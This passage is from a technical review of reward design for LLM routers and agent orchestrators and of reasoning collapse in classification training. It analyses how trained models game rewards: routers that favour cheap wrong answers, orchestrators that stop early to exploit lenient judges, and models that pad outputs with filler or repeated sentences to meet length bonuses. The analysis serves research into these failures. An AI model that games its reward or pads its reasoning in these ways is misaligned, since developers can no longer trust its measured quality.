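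### Router-R1 and its format gate

Zhang, Feng and You (2025), in *Router-R1*, put the gate in a different place. Their router is a 3-billion-parameter model that alternates between reasoning and calling one of six larger models, up to four times per question. They trained it on 14,000 factual questions with this reward:

R = format + (1 − α) × match + α × thrift

The format reward is −1 if the output breaks the required structure and 0 otherwise. Match is 1 if the answer is identical to the key and 0 otherwise. Thrift runs from 0 for the most expensive calls to 1 for the cheapest, and α sets its weight. When the format is wrong, the other two terms become zero, which Zhang and colleagues present as a guard against reward hacking. Without the format reward, training was less stable and the router often produced meaningless text.

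This prevents malformed text from earning the reward for low cost, but a wrong answer in the right format still earns it. At an α of 0.6, a wrong answer from the cheapest calls scores 0.6, while a correct answer from the most expensive calls scores 0.4. That wrong answer scores higher than that correct one whenever α is above 0.5, as it was in all four runs with a cost term. The table averages the results over four question sets and converts α to the equivalent lambda, α / (1 − α), on normalised cost.

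| Strategy | Equivalent lambda | Exact match | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router, α = 0 | 0 | 39.0% | 134.6 |
| Router, α = 0.6 | 1.5 | 38.9% | 116.0 |
| Router, α = 0.7 | 2.3 | 27.2% | 27.0 |
| Router, α = 0.8 | 4 | 25.8% | 25.9 |
| Router, α = 0.9 | 9 | 22.9% | 5.7 |
| Always the largest model | – | 30.1% | 19.5 |

Between 0.6 and 0.7, cost fell by more than three quarters and accuracy by almost 12 points. At 0.7 the router was on average both less accurate and more expensive than always calling the largest model. A heavy weight on cost cannot explain that, because the simpler strategy was better on both measures. The router seems not to have learned that strategy during training.

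The way Zhang and colleagues scale the reward for low cost may have made the drop steeper. They compare each cost with the 5th and 95th percentiles of the last 1,000 costs, so the scale shrinks as the router becomes cheaper, and a saving of the same size earns more reward. ACOER's shrinking length budget has the same effect.

The main results, including an average exact match of 41.6% over seven benchmarks, come from runs with α at zero. In the published examples without a cost term, the router always called Llama-3.1-70B, the most capable model available. With a cost term, it called an 8-billion-parameter model first and moved to the larger one when the small model could not help. The prompt tells the called models to admit when they can't answer. If the small model instead gave a confident wrong answer, the router would have much less reason to call the larger one.

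Even with an answer key, a bad output can pass. One question asked which of two films had the director who died earlier. The router wrote that one director had died later but still named his film, and this answer matched the key.

### What the gate protects against

Suppose K is 1 and lambda is 0.5. A cheap model succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of 0.1, and a strong model succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 0.6. Their expected gated rewards are 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 and 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, so the strong model's is higher. The table shows what happens when the judge makes mistakes, with the additive reward for comparison. These figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in an experiment.

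| Judge | Gated: cheap | Gated: strong | Additive: cheap | Additive: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.570 | **0.630** | 0.550 | **0.600** |
| Passes 25% of the cheap model's failures | **0.665** | 0.630 | **0.650** | 0.600 |
| Passes 25% of both models' failures | **0.665** | 0.648 | **0.650** | 0.625 |
| Rejects 20% of both models' successes | 0.456 | **0.504** | **0.430** | 0.420 |

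If the judge passes a quarter of the cheap model's failures, that model's pass rate rises from 60% to 70%, which is enough to reverse the ranking. The cheap model ranks higher once its pass rate exceeds 66.3% under the gated reward or 65% under the additive one, so the gate adds very little protection here. The router still gets the reward for savings when the judge accepts a bad answer. Passing the same share of both models' failures also favours the cheap model, because it fails more often.

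A judge that is too strict does less harm. If it rejects the same share of good answers from both models, both gated rewards shrink by the same factor and the ranking does not change. Under the additive reward, the same errors reverse the ranking because they raise the effective lambda.

The gate also helps on hard tasks. If the strong model succeeds only 20% of the time, its average additive reward is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, which is worse than the zero earned by an empty answer that costs nothing. With the gate, the strong model averages 0.14 and the empty answer still earns zero. The gate also stops GRPO from favouring cheaper attempts in groups where every attempt fails.

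This protection leaves wasted spending on failures unpenalized. A model with a 2% chance of success at a cost of 0.6 earns 0.014 on average, more than the 0.010 from a free attempt with a 1% chance. Designers also have to keep lambda × C below K, or an expensive success will earn less than a failure.

### When success means passing a judge's threshold

Qian and colleagues list rubric-based correctness among possible measures of success. A rubric usually gives a graded score, so a reward that requires success needs a cut-off score. The consequences described here are again inferred from the formula, since neither router's experiments isolate them.

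In this example, the cut-off is 0.70. The cheap path has an average judged score of 0.78 and costs 0.1, while the strong path averages 0.90 and costs 0.3. K and lambda stay at 1 and 0.5. Each path's scores follow a bell curve around its average, and "spread" means the standard deviation of that curve.

| Reward | Cheap path | Strong path |
|---|---|---|
| Score × (K − lambda × C), no cut-off | 0.741 | **0.765** |
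| Cut-off at 0.70, spread of 0.05 | **0.898** | 0.850 |
| Cut-off at 0.70, spread of 0.10 | 0.749 | **0.831** |

With the cut-off, a score of 0.71 earns as much as a score of 0.95, so aiming for higher quality helps only by making a score below the cut-off less likely. When scores are consistent, the cheap path passes about 95% of the time and earns more reward than the strong path. When scores vary more, the cheap path fails so often that the strong path is worth its cost. A more consistent judge can therefore lead the controller to choose work closer to the minimum.

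The cut-off also changes which biases matter. If the judge overrates outputs that would pass anyway, the reward doesn't change. But suppose the cheap path's outputs merit an average score of 0.67, with a spread of 0.05, and the judge adds 0.10 for a confident style. The cheap path's reward then rises from 0.26 to 0.87, above the strong path's 0.85. Without a cut-off, the same bias raises it from 0.64 to 0.73, still below the strong path's 0.765.

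### The formula and sensitivity to lambda

Pulishetty, Ghantasala and colleagues (2025), in *One Head, Many Models*, compared an additive rule for choosing models with a multiplicative one. In their notation s is quality, c is cost, and λ is the user's willingness to pay, so a higher λ puts less weight on cost:

additive: s − c/λ

multiplicative: s × exp(−c/λ)

When costs are small, the exponential is close to 1 − c/λ, so the multiplicative rule is nearly the same as xRouter's reward with graded quality in place of success. Pulishetty and colleagues tested both rules on oracle routers, which know every model's true score and cost in advance. In four pools of models, average quality was 4 to 14 times less sensitive to λ under the multiplicative rule. Neither rule consistently gave a better overall trade-off between quality and cost.

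They attribute the stability to the exponential being bounded. A simpler explanation for pass/fail scores is that a failure scores zero and any success scores above zero, so the oracle chooses the cheapest successful model at every λ. Under the additive rule, it chooses a cheaper model that fails when success costs too much. Most of the test sets used exact matching, which is pass/fail, so this probably explains much of the result.

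A working router can only estimate each model's chance of success, so its choice again depends on lambda, the weight on cost. In the earlier example with the gated reward, the router picks the cheap model once lambda exceeds 0.625. A router whose choices stay stable as lambda changes is also no less sensitive to a biased judge, since both rules take the judged quality as given.

### OpenAI's GPT-5 router

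The most widely used router with published training signals was part of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on signals "including when users switch models, preference rates for responses, and measured correctness".

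The list names no cost term, so there is no documented basis for calling this a composite reward, though the word "including" allows for other signals. Two of the three named signals depend on users' reactions, which can miss errors. Users have no reason to switch models over a mistake they don't notice, and they may prefer a reply because it came quickly.

Soon after the launch, OpenAI added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes beside the automatic one, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. On 11 December 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company stopped automatically switching users of the free and low-priced Go plans to the reasoning model. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select reasoning themselves. OpenAI said the change was meant to maximise choice. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest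 Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed it to cost, which OpenAI's note did not mention.

A later OpenAI help page for GPT-5.5 described a setting to turn automatic switching on or off. By late October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* told users to choose a thinking level themselves. The automatic setting was no longer available on the web for the Plus and Pro plans, but it remained in ChatGPT Business.

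OpenAI faces a related trade-off in choosing how long its reasoning models think by default. It said that it adjusts such defaults through experiments that balance answer quality against speed, and it shortened the default thinking time in January 2026 after observing that users preferred faster responses.

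## An agent orchestrator rewarded for graded quality minus compute

A router mostly selects which model gets a query, whereas an orchestrator selects the next agent after every step and determines when the work is finished. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian et al., 2025) introduced an orchestrator called Puppeteer, whose reward is close to the plain formula of measured quality minus lambda times compute cost. Quality is 1 or 0 on tasks with an answer key and a score between 0 and 1 on open-ended tasks. The reward has no quality gate, so a poor output still gets credit for any compute it saved.

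### How Puppeteer works

Each agent in Puppeteer combines a language model, a way of reasoning and a set of tools. Some agents break a task into parts, while others criticise a draft or refine it. The tools include web search and a program that runs code. The orchestrator is itself a language model, a variant of Llama 3.1, and a run proceeds as follows:

1. The orchestrator takes in the task and the agents' work so far, and gives each available agent a probability.
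2. It samples one agent, which carries out a step.
3. The agent's output becomes part of the shared record, and the orchestrator chooses again.
4. The run ends when the orchestrator picks a special agent, the Terminator, or reaches the step limit, which is four by default.

The orchestrator can explore up to three chains of agents in parallel, and a majority vote combines their results.

Training can therefore make the choice to stop more or less likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 papers and systems, including Puppeteer, and found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. Puppeteer seems to train it implicitly, because its orchestrator chooses between the Terminator and the other agents.

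Training changes only the orchestrator, not the agents, which limits how the orchestrator could game a quality score. It cannot learn to write in a style that gets inflated scores, but it can learn to call agents that already write that way, or to stop at a point where the score is higher than the work deserves.

### The reward

Dang and colleagues define the reward backwards from the last step, T:

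last step: R_T = r − λ × C_T

earlier steps: R_t = γ × R_(t+1) − λ × C_t

cost of step t: C_t = F × log(1 + t/φ)

Here r is the quality of the final output, φ is the maximum number of steps, and F is the computation used in the step, measured in tokens or arithmetic operations. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Dang and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.1. Without discounting, the total reward for a run is r minus λ times the sum of the step costs.

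The logarithm raises the penalty per token with each step. With a limit of four steps, the penalty for calling an agent is 3.1 times as large in the fourth step as in the first for the same number of tokens. The reward therefore favours calling fewer agents that use many tokens, and calling them earlier.

The training algorithm is REINFORCE. In the version that Dang and colleagues print, it multiplies the update for every choice in a run by the run's total reward. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by a group's standard deviation, so lambda keeps its influence even when every attempt at a task fails. However, a useless step in a successful run gets the same reinforcement as a useful one, and only averaging over many runs can separate them. Dang and colleagues used 200 samples for training and suggest that this may have been too few for some tasks.

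### The incentive to stop early

The table shows the penalty for extra steps when φ is 4, lambda is 0.1 and the logarithm is natural. For simplicity, it assumes that F is 1 in every step and γ is 1.

| Steps in the run | Charge for the last step | Total charge | Quality gain needed over one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.022 | – |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.119 | 0.097 |
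| 4 | 0.069 | 0.188 | 0.166 |

Three more steps must raise measured quality by about 0.17 to offset their compute penalty. On a task with an answer key, they must raise the chance of a correct answer by 17 percentage points. On an open-ended task, a score of 0.60 after one step must become at least 0.77 after four. The actual discount factor raises the required score to 0.79, because it shrinks the quality term once for every step after the first.

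F has a much larger effect. The gain needed would be 0.33 if F were 2 in every step, and 0.08 if it were 0.5. The main text of the paper does not give the scale of F, so a lambda of 0.1 could mean a mild penalty or a severe one. The step limit, φ, is also slightly uncertain, because the settings list a run length of four but a figure caption gives the default depth as two. If φ is 2, a second step would have to add 0.07.

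The orchestrator can also reduce its compute penalty without stopping. The penalty for four steps by agents with an F of 0.25 totals 0.047, which is less than the penalty for two steps by agents with an F of 1.

Stopping early is often the right choice. When Dang and colleagues varied the limits on the length and number of chains, going beyond the default used more compute and could reduce accuracy. Stopping early becomes a problem when extra steps would help but the quality score misses part of the benefit. Suppose three more steps raise true quality by 0.20, slightly more than the reward deducts for their compute. By the condition for a biased judge, if the score overrates one-step outputs by just 0.04, stopping after one step earns a higher reward than continuing.

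Zhang's survey lists several ways of gaming rewards in multi-agent systems, and many of them involve too much activity. Orchestrators start agents that do nothing useful, and agents make redundant tool calls or write longer messages to please a judge. A penalty on compute reduces the reward for all of these. In Puppeteer, the more likely failure is doing too little work, provided the result still gets a good enough quality score.

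### What the quality scores reward

Two of Puppeteer's four test sets are open-ended. In SRDD, the agents produce software from written requirements. In CommonGen-Hard, they write coherent sentences that connect seemingly unrelated concepts. Dang and colleagues do not state which score they use as r on these tasks, but the benchmarks' own metrics are the obvious candidates.

The SRDD metric combines completeness, executability and consistency. The paper names these components without giving formulas for them and refers to earlier work for the details. Their weaknesses depend on those details:

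- **Executability** presumably concerns whether the program runs. A program with few functions is easier to get running than one with everything the user asked for.
- **Completeness** would penalise the small program if the metric compared it with the list of requirements. If the metric only looked for unfinished passages in the code, a small program without gaps would pass.
- **Consistency** between program and requirements would be hard to fake in a test of behaviour. In a comparison of texts, names and comments that repeat the user's words could raise the score.

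The score also depends on how the metric combines its components. A program that doesn't run scores zero if the metric multiplies them, but could still get 0.67 if it averages them.

For CommonGen-Hard, the metric covers grammar, relevance, logical consistency and the share of the concepts that the text includes. One plain sentence that mentions every concept could do well on all four, and a short sentence leaves less room for grammatical errors. Dang and colleagues write that the task also tests creative expression, but none of the four components obviously measures it. Dull sentences could therefore replace inventive ones without lowering the score, even if the metric measured all four components accurately.

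All of these are possible weaknesses. The paper gives no examples of trained runs that exploited them.

### Results

Dang and colleagues tested Puppeteer with a pool of small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and a pool of larger models such as GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-405B. For each pool, they tried one version whose agents ran on different models and one whose agents all ran on the same model. The table gives scores for an initial and a later phase of training. GSM-Hard (arithmetic) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) have answer keys.

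| Version | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Pro | SRDD | CommonGen-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pool, mixed | 0.560 → 0.540 | 0.570 → 0.630 | 0.665 → 0.627 | 0.714 → 0.733 |
| Small pool, Llama-3.1-8B only | 0.247 → 0.480 | 0.450 → 0.520 | 0.698 → 0.725 | 0.632 → 0.734 |
| Large pool, mixed | 0.660 → 0.700 | 0.740 → 0.830 | 0.619 → 0.764 | 0.738 → 0.799 |
| Large pool, Llama-3.1-405B only | 0.540 → 0.610 | 0.691 → 0.760 | 0.626 → 0.770 | 0.811 → 0.842 |

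Scores rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both declines came from the mixed version in the small pool, where the software score fell from 0.6653 to 0.6266 and arithmetic accuracy fell by two points. That version's average over the four test sets still rose slightly, from 0.627 to 0.632.

Some of the gains look smaller next to the paper's other systems. In the large pool, the mixed version started with a lower software score than GPT-4o-mini alone (0.682), so part of its improvement only made up for a poor start. On CommonGen-Hard, its final score of 0.799 was still below the 0.812 that Llama-3.1-405B scored alone. MacNet, a multi-agent system with a fixed structure, scored 0.882 there but only 0.423 on SRDD, so the two open-ended metrics evidently reward quite different things.

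The paper plots token use and the number of agents but does not tabulate them. In the mixed version with large models, both fell during training. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the orchestrator calling the Terminator sooner, and argue that strong models can finish early without losing quality. With small models, the number of agents stayed roughly constant, and the savings came mainly from choosing agents that used less compute. When all agents used Llama-3.1-8B, the orchestrator had fewer low-compute alternatives to choose from, and token use did not fall consistently on some tasks. In a separate comparison on MMLU-Pro, higher values of lambda reduced both token use and the number of agents.

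Dang and colleagues also track the ratio of performance to token cost. The ratio rose on most tasks, but it can rise even when the work gets worse. The software score in the small mixed pool fell by 5.8%, so cutting tokens by more than that would have raised the ratio. An output with a quality of 0.3 at 1,000 tokens has a better ratio than one with a quality of 0.8 at 3,000.

### Trade-off or gaming

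The decline in the small pool's software score is weak evidence of gaming. A controller that exploited the SRDD metric would keep that score high while the programs got worse. A lower score with less compute is consistent with a trade-off, which the reward can favour. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a four-step run whose agents used 21% less compute would save enough to offset the loss of 0.039. This fits the observation that small-model runs saved compute by using less compute-intensive agents, not by stopping sooner. Arithmetic accuracy also fell in that pool, and those answers were checked against a key, so there was no biased judge to exploit.

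Chance could explain both declines. Even if each phase had included 200 arithmetic problems, the two phases' scores would typically differ by about five points at random, more than twice the observed drop. If the software scores had a spread of 0.3 between individual tasks, the phase averages would typically differ by 0.03 with 200 tasks per phase, close to the observed drop of 0.039. The paper marks statistical significance for the other systems' scores but not for the changes between Puppeteer's two phases.

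Gaming would be easier to miss where the scores rose. The large mixed version gained 0.145 on software while using fewer agents. The orchestrator may have learned to skip agents that spoiled good drafts. It may also have learned to choose agents whose simpler programs ran more reliably but did less. Either change would produce the same rise in score and fall in cost.

The tasks with answer keys offer a rough comparison. If training mainly exploited the open-ended metrics, those scores would probably have risen more than accuracy did. Averaged over the four versions, accuracy rose by 0.077 and the open-ended scores by 0.061. Much of the rise in accuracy comes from a jump of 0.233 on GSM-Hard, and without it the average is 0.054. The figures show no obvious inflation of the open-ended scores, but they can't rule it out, because a gain of 0.06 in accuracy is not the same amount of improvement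 as a gain of 0.06 on a composite metric.

### What an independent check would involve

Dang and colleagues report no measure of quality other than the metrics, so their experiments cannot separate real improvement from gaming. A suitable check would run the orchestrator on the same tasks before and after training and judge the outputs by a standard not used in the reward.

People could write tests for each function in the software requirements and keep those tests out of training. A program that starts reliably but lacks half its functions would then fail, whatever its SRDD score. For CommonGen-Hard, readers could compare pairs of outputs without knowing which came from the trained orchestrator. About 200 pairs would usually be enough to detect a 60–40 preference. Using another language model for the comparisons would cost less than using human readers, but if it made the same errors as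 the metric, it would approve the same bad outputs.

If the metric rose while the tests or readers found no improvement or a decline, gaming would be the likely explanation. If the metric and their assessments of quality both fell along with compute use, the orchestrator would have made a trade-off, and the designers would need to decide whether lambda was too high.

Training another orchestrator with lambda at zero would show how much the compute penalty contributed. Dang and colleagues say that without the penalty the system reverts to large-scale collaboration, possibly with better performance, but they do not report the independent comparison needed here. If both orchestrators inflated the metric equally, the metric alone would be at fault. If only the orchestrator trained with the penalty did so, the metric probably scores outputs that used little compute too highly.

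The check should also sort outputs by number of steps and by how much compute the agents use, to see whether the metric overrates low-compute runs more than high-compute ones.

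## Netflix's yes-or-no judgements of sensitivity and quality

A model's reasoning can get shorter even when the reward does not penalise tokens. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed this in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, where they trained a model to check content against Netflix's internal guidelines. They then tried three rewards for longer reasoning, and the model gamed two of them.

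Each of the four tasks calls for a yes-or-no judgement. Two concern sensitivity, and ask whether a user's query breaks the guidelines and whether a generated response complies with them. The other two concern quality, and ask whether the text of a response addresses the query and whether the catalogue title in it does. Human annotators used Netflix's production rubrics to label the examples, and their labels served as the answer key in training and testing, so the model's measured quality is its agreement with the annotators' opinions.

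Dong and colleagues score the models by macro-F1. For one of the two answers, say "yes", precision is the share of the model's "yes" verdicts that match the label, and recall is the share of the items labelled "yes" that the model finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. If 80% of the labels are "no", a model that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.44. The scores are averages over five runs, with a standard deviation below 0.01. The paper does not say whether the model was trained separately for each run, which matters because repeating the same training can give very different results, as it did in mathematics.

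### Training on the label alone

The experiments used two open models with 7 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is weaker. An output received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise. Training lasted 400 steps of GRPO, with eight outputs per prompt. The table gives macro-F1 before and after training.

| Task | Model | Untrained, no reasoning | Untrained, with reasoning | After GRPO |
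|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | Qwen | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Query sensitivity | Mistral | 0.707 | 0.724 | 0.765 |
| Response sensitivity | Qwen | 0.561 | 0.520 | 0.493 |
| Response sensitivity | Mistral | 0.555 | 0.646 | 0.672 |
| Quality of text | Qwen | 0.458 | 0.512 | 0.558 |
| Quality of text | Mistral | 0.402 | 0.465 | 0.490 |
| Quality of title | Qwen | 0.544 | 0.539 | 0.519 |
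| Quality of title | Mistral | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.535 |

Mistral improved on every task compared with its own untrained reasoning. Qwen improved on one task and declined on three, with the largest decline on query sensitivity.

After about 70 steps, Qwen's outputs became much shorter, falling from about 300 tokens to about 170 on query sensitivity. Dong and colleagues call this reasoning collapse and describe the reasoning as shrinking towards zero length, but 170 tokens is still more than half the earlier length.

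Their explanation is that guessing the label earns at least as much reward as reasoning, "at a fraction of the token cost". But the reward has no penalty for tokens, so saving them could not have earned the model anything. The reward did, however, give a lucky guess as much as a verdict reached by careful reasoning. That matters more on a yes-or-no task than in mathematics, where a guess hardly ever matches the key. If short outputs matched the label at least as often as long ones, nothing in the reward discouraged the model from dropping the long ones. Tiny differences in length, which are suspected of determining the advantages in the mathematics collapses, cannot do so here, because eight correct outputs all earn exactly 1.

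The algorithm may have contributed in another way. Standard GRPO averages each update over the tokens of an output, which reinforces each token of a short correct answer more strongly than each token of a long one. The variant Dr. GRPO removes this averaging, but Qwen's F1 on query sensitivity still fell, to 0.758. With GSPO, which works on whole outputs instead of single tokens, it fell to 0.762. Dong and colleagues do not report output lengths for either variant.

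The fall in F1 does not have to mean that Qwen earned less reward. The reward counts correct verdicts, whereas macro-F1 gives both answers equal weight, and the two can move in opposite directions when one answer is rare. Take 1,000 queries, of which 200 are sensitive:

- One model flags 180 of the sensitive queries and 130 of the harmless ones. It is right 850 times, and its macro-F1 is 0.80.
- A more reluctant model flags 90 of the sensitive queries and 20 of the harmless ones. It is right 870 times, but its macro-F1 is 0.75.

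The reluctant model earns more reward although it misses over half of the sensitive queries. The two F1 scores are close to Qwen's before and after training. The assumed 80–20 split is also plausible, because a later version of Qwen had an accuracy of 90.6% and a macro-F1 of 0.851, about what that split produces if false positives and false negatives are equally common. So Qwen may have learned to favour the common answer, with or without long reasoning. Its accuracy before training and after training on the label alone would show whether this happened, but the paper reports neither.

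The timing also casts doubt on shorter reasoning as the cause of the decline. Dong and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best validation F1. If shorter reasoning caused the decline, a checkpoint from the first 70 steps, when the reasoning was still long, should have scored close to the original 0.805. Either F1 fell before the reasoning shrank, or the comparison left out the earliest checkpoints, or the validation scores did not predict the test scores well.

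Dong and colleagues attribute the contrast between the models to mathematical training. In their view, Qwen applies a rigid, proof-like style to questions that call for human judgement, while Mistral uses its reasoning as a flexible scratchpad. Comparing these two models cannot establish this, because they differ in their data, design and starting scores. A better test would compare two versions of the same model, one with extensive mathematical training and one without.

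### Three ways of paying for length

Dong and colleagues added a term to the reward that favours longer output, to keep Qwen reasoning. This is the opposite of a cost, as if lambda were negative, but it creates the same opportunity for gaming, because filler raises the token count just as useful reasoning does.

In the version with an unlimited bonus, the reward rose with output length, and Qwen produced repetitive nonsense until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. The paper does not give the formula for this version. If the bonus was 0.0002 per token, the weight given for the final version, an output of that length would have received a bonus of 1.64 points, more than the 1 point for a correct verdict. Many outputs probably hit the limit before giving a verdict.

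The next version had a target length of 1,000 tokens:

reward = label match + λ × min(0, length − 1,000)

The second term is zero at or above the target and negative below it. With λ at 0.0002, a 170-token output loses 0.166. Filler avoids this deduction as well as reasoning does. Qwen's outputs grew smoothly to about 990 tokens, but Dong and colleagues found that the extra text was coherent filler followed by a guess.

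The last version, which they recommend, pays only for length in correct outputs:

reward = 1 + λ × length, if the verdict is correct and the length is below 1,000

reward = 1 or 0 for all other outputs, depending on the verdict

They tested all three on Qwen alone, on two of the four tasks.

| Reward | Query sensitivity: F1 | Tokens | Quality of title: F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.805 | 300 | 0.539 | 280 |
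| Label only | 0.749 | 170 | 0.519 | 150 |
| Unlimited bonus | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
| Penalty below 1,000 tokens | 0.760 | 990 | 0.525 | 950 |
| Bonus for correct outputs below 1,000 tokens | **0.851** | 980 | **0.572** | 960 |

The correct-only bonus gave the best F1 on both tasks, by a margin much larger than the variation between runs. This is good evidence that the bonus works better than the other two rewards in this set-up, but weaker evidence that Qwen learned to use its reasoning.

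The condition ties the bonus only to the verdict, so a correct guess after 980 tokens of filler earns 1.196, the same as a correct verdict after 980 tokens of careful thought. The average length of Qwen's outputs, just under the 1,000-token target, also looks like a response to the formula. A correct output of 999 tokens earns almost 1.2, but one of 1,000 tokens earns only 1, because the formula removes the whole bonus at the target instead of capping it. Some queries must be easier than others, so reasoning that matched how much each query required would probably vary more in length and be shorter on average.

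The formulas do not fully explain why the correct-only bonus did so much better than the penalty. Once all eight outputs to a prompt are about 980 tokens long, correct outputs have nearly the same reward as each other, and so do wrong ones. GRPO's normalisation then produces practically the same advantages under both rewards, so any difference has to arise while the outputs are still growing. The penalty also favours longer wrong outputs, which the correct-only bonus does not, and when all eight verdicts are wrong, length alone determines the penalty's advantages. When all eight are correct, length alone determines the advantages under both rewards, and both favour longer outputs. If Qwen's verdicts had an 85% chance of being correct on every query, all eight would be correct in 27% of groups.

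Dong and colleagues leave to future work whether the written reasoning determines the verdict. One test would be to cut the reasoning short, or replace it with reasoning about another query, and count how often the verdict changes. If it rarely changed, the 980 tokens of reasoning would be mostly filler and would not explain why the classifier is better.

### Similar shrinkage at Meta and in a judge of research ideas

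A team at Meta had seen the same thing in content moderation. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether content violates a policy. When the accuracy reward depended only on the final label, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some explanations were meaningless, followed only by "true" or "false".

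As the explanations shrank during training, an LLM judge and a separate error detector found fewer factual errors in them. Liu and colleagues recognised that this was mostly because shorter explanations make fewer statements that could be wrong, not because the models had a better grasp of the facts. A developer who tracked only the error rate would have mistaken the loss of the explanations for progress.

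Their remedy combined four equally weighted scores: the correct label, the right format, a length within a set range, and the quality of the reasoning, which an LLM judge or people graded against a rubric. The table shows the F1 scores on one moderation task, with confidence intervals in brackets. The paper doesn't describe them as macro-F1, so they are not comparable with Netflix's.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
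|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Label, format, length and rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The length score made no difference to one model and may have helped the other, though the intervals overlap widely. Most of the gain for Qwen3-8B came with the rubric, which suggests that extra words are useful mainly when something checks their content.

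The equal weights can also reward a wrong verdict more than a correct one. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a correct verdict in the right format with no explanation earns 0.50, while a wrong verdict in the same format earns 0.75 if its explanation has the right length and satisfies the rubric judge. Liu and colleagues do not report that their models exploited this, but they found that models first trained on labelled examples wrote plausible explanations tailored to the expected label, even where the policy did not support them. A lenient judge might accept such explanations.

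Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report a more extreme case in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They trained a model based on Qwen3-8B to predict, from descriptions of two research ideas, which would score higher on a given benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3, with up to 1 more point for marking the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Near training step 24,000, the outputs suddenly became very long and the reward dropped. The outputs then shrank to 9 tokens, just enough for the format markers and the answer, and the reward returned to its earlier level.

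To prevent this, Mule and colleagues penalised responses shorter than 600 characters. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its answer. Like Qwen's filler at Netflix, the repetition met a length requirement without adding reasoning.

The labels in this experiment came from published benchmark results, not opinions. This counts against part of Dong and colleagues' explanation, that reasoning collapses on subjective tasks because they lack an agreed path to the answer. A choice between two answers seems to be enough to cause the collapse. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment, by contrast, GRPO without a length term shortened answers by only about a quarter and left accuracy unchanged.

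The three studies also differ in the weight they gave to a penalty that developers often subtract from the reward when a model drifts from its original behaviour. Dong and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.04, and outputs on query sensitivity shrank by a little over 40%. Liu and colleagues set it to zero, and explanations shrank by more than 80%. Mule and colleagues used 0.00001, and outputs shrank to 9 tokens. A weak penalty may have allowed the outputs to shrink further, but the tasks, models and length of training also differed.

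Reinforcement learning does not generally shorten outputs. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), three models trained with their thinking mode switched off began to write as if it were on. A judge compared responses from the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, before and after training, and rated the trained version's response as more like thinking in 94% of comparisons.

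### Whether the tasks needed reasoning

Losing the reasoning does harm only if the reasoning was useful, and Dong and colleagues' tests of two unnamed proprietary models suggest that it often was not. The general-purpose model did better without explicit reasoning on three of the four tasks, for example scoring 0.901 against 0.887 on query sensitivity. Most of the differences were small, and on response sensitivity the gap was only 0.003. That gap widened when the model took a majority vote over eight attempts, scoring 0.690 without reasoning and 0.574 with it.

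The proprietary reasoning model also scored below the general-purpose one on every task, but the two differ in more than their reasoning. Comparing the reasoning model's low and high effort settings is fairer. At high effort, it scored lower on query sensitivity and text quality, higher on response sensitivity, and about the same on title quality.

Before training, reasoning helped Qwen judge query sensitivity and text quality. Only the query task neatly fits a collapse of reasoning, since training removed reasoning that had helped and left F1 at 0.749, almost exactly the score without reasoning. On response sensitivity and title quality, reasoning had hurt performance. If losing it were the only effect of training, F1 should have risen towards the score without reasoning, but it fell below both baselines. Something else must have gone wrong, such as a drift towards the more common answer.

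Results from other classification tasks also suggest that short outputs can be harmless. In *GenCLS++*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to sort text into categories, and in some runs the responses quickly got shorter. They then trained models to give the category directly, and these did better than models that reasoned first. Shortening was also harmless in the earlier task about flaws in stories.

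The same can happen when the answer is not a category. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a small model that reads several candidate solutions and produces a final answer. Its responses shortened quickly during training, and a version trained without reasoning was only slightly less accurate. The candidates already contained the reasoning, so the model had little to add. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports that performance on VQA-Rad, a set of questions about medical scans, fell as thinking grew longer.

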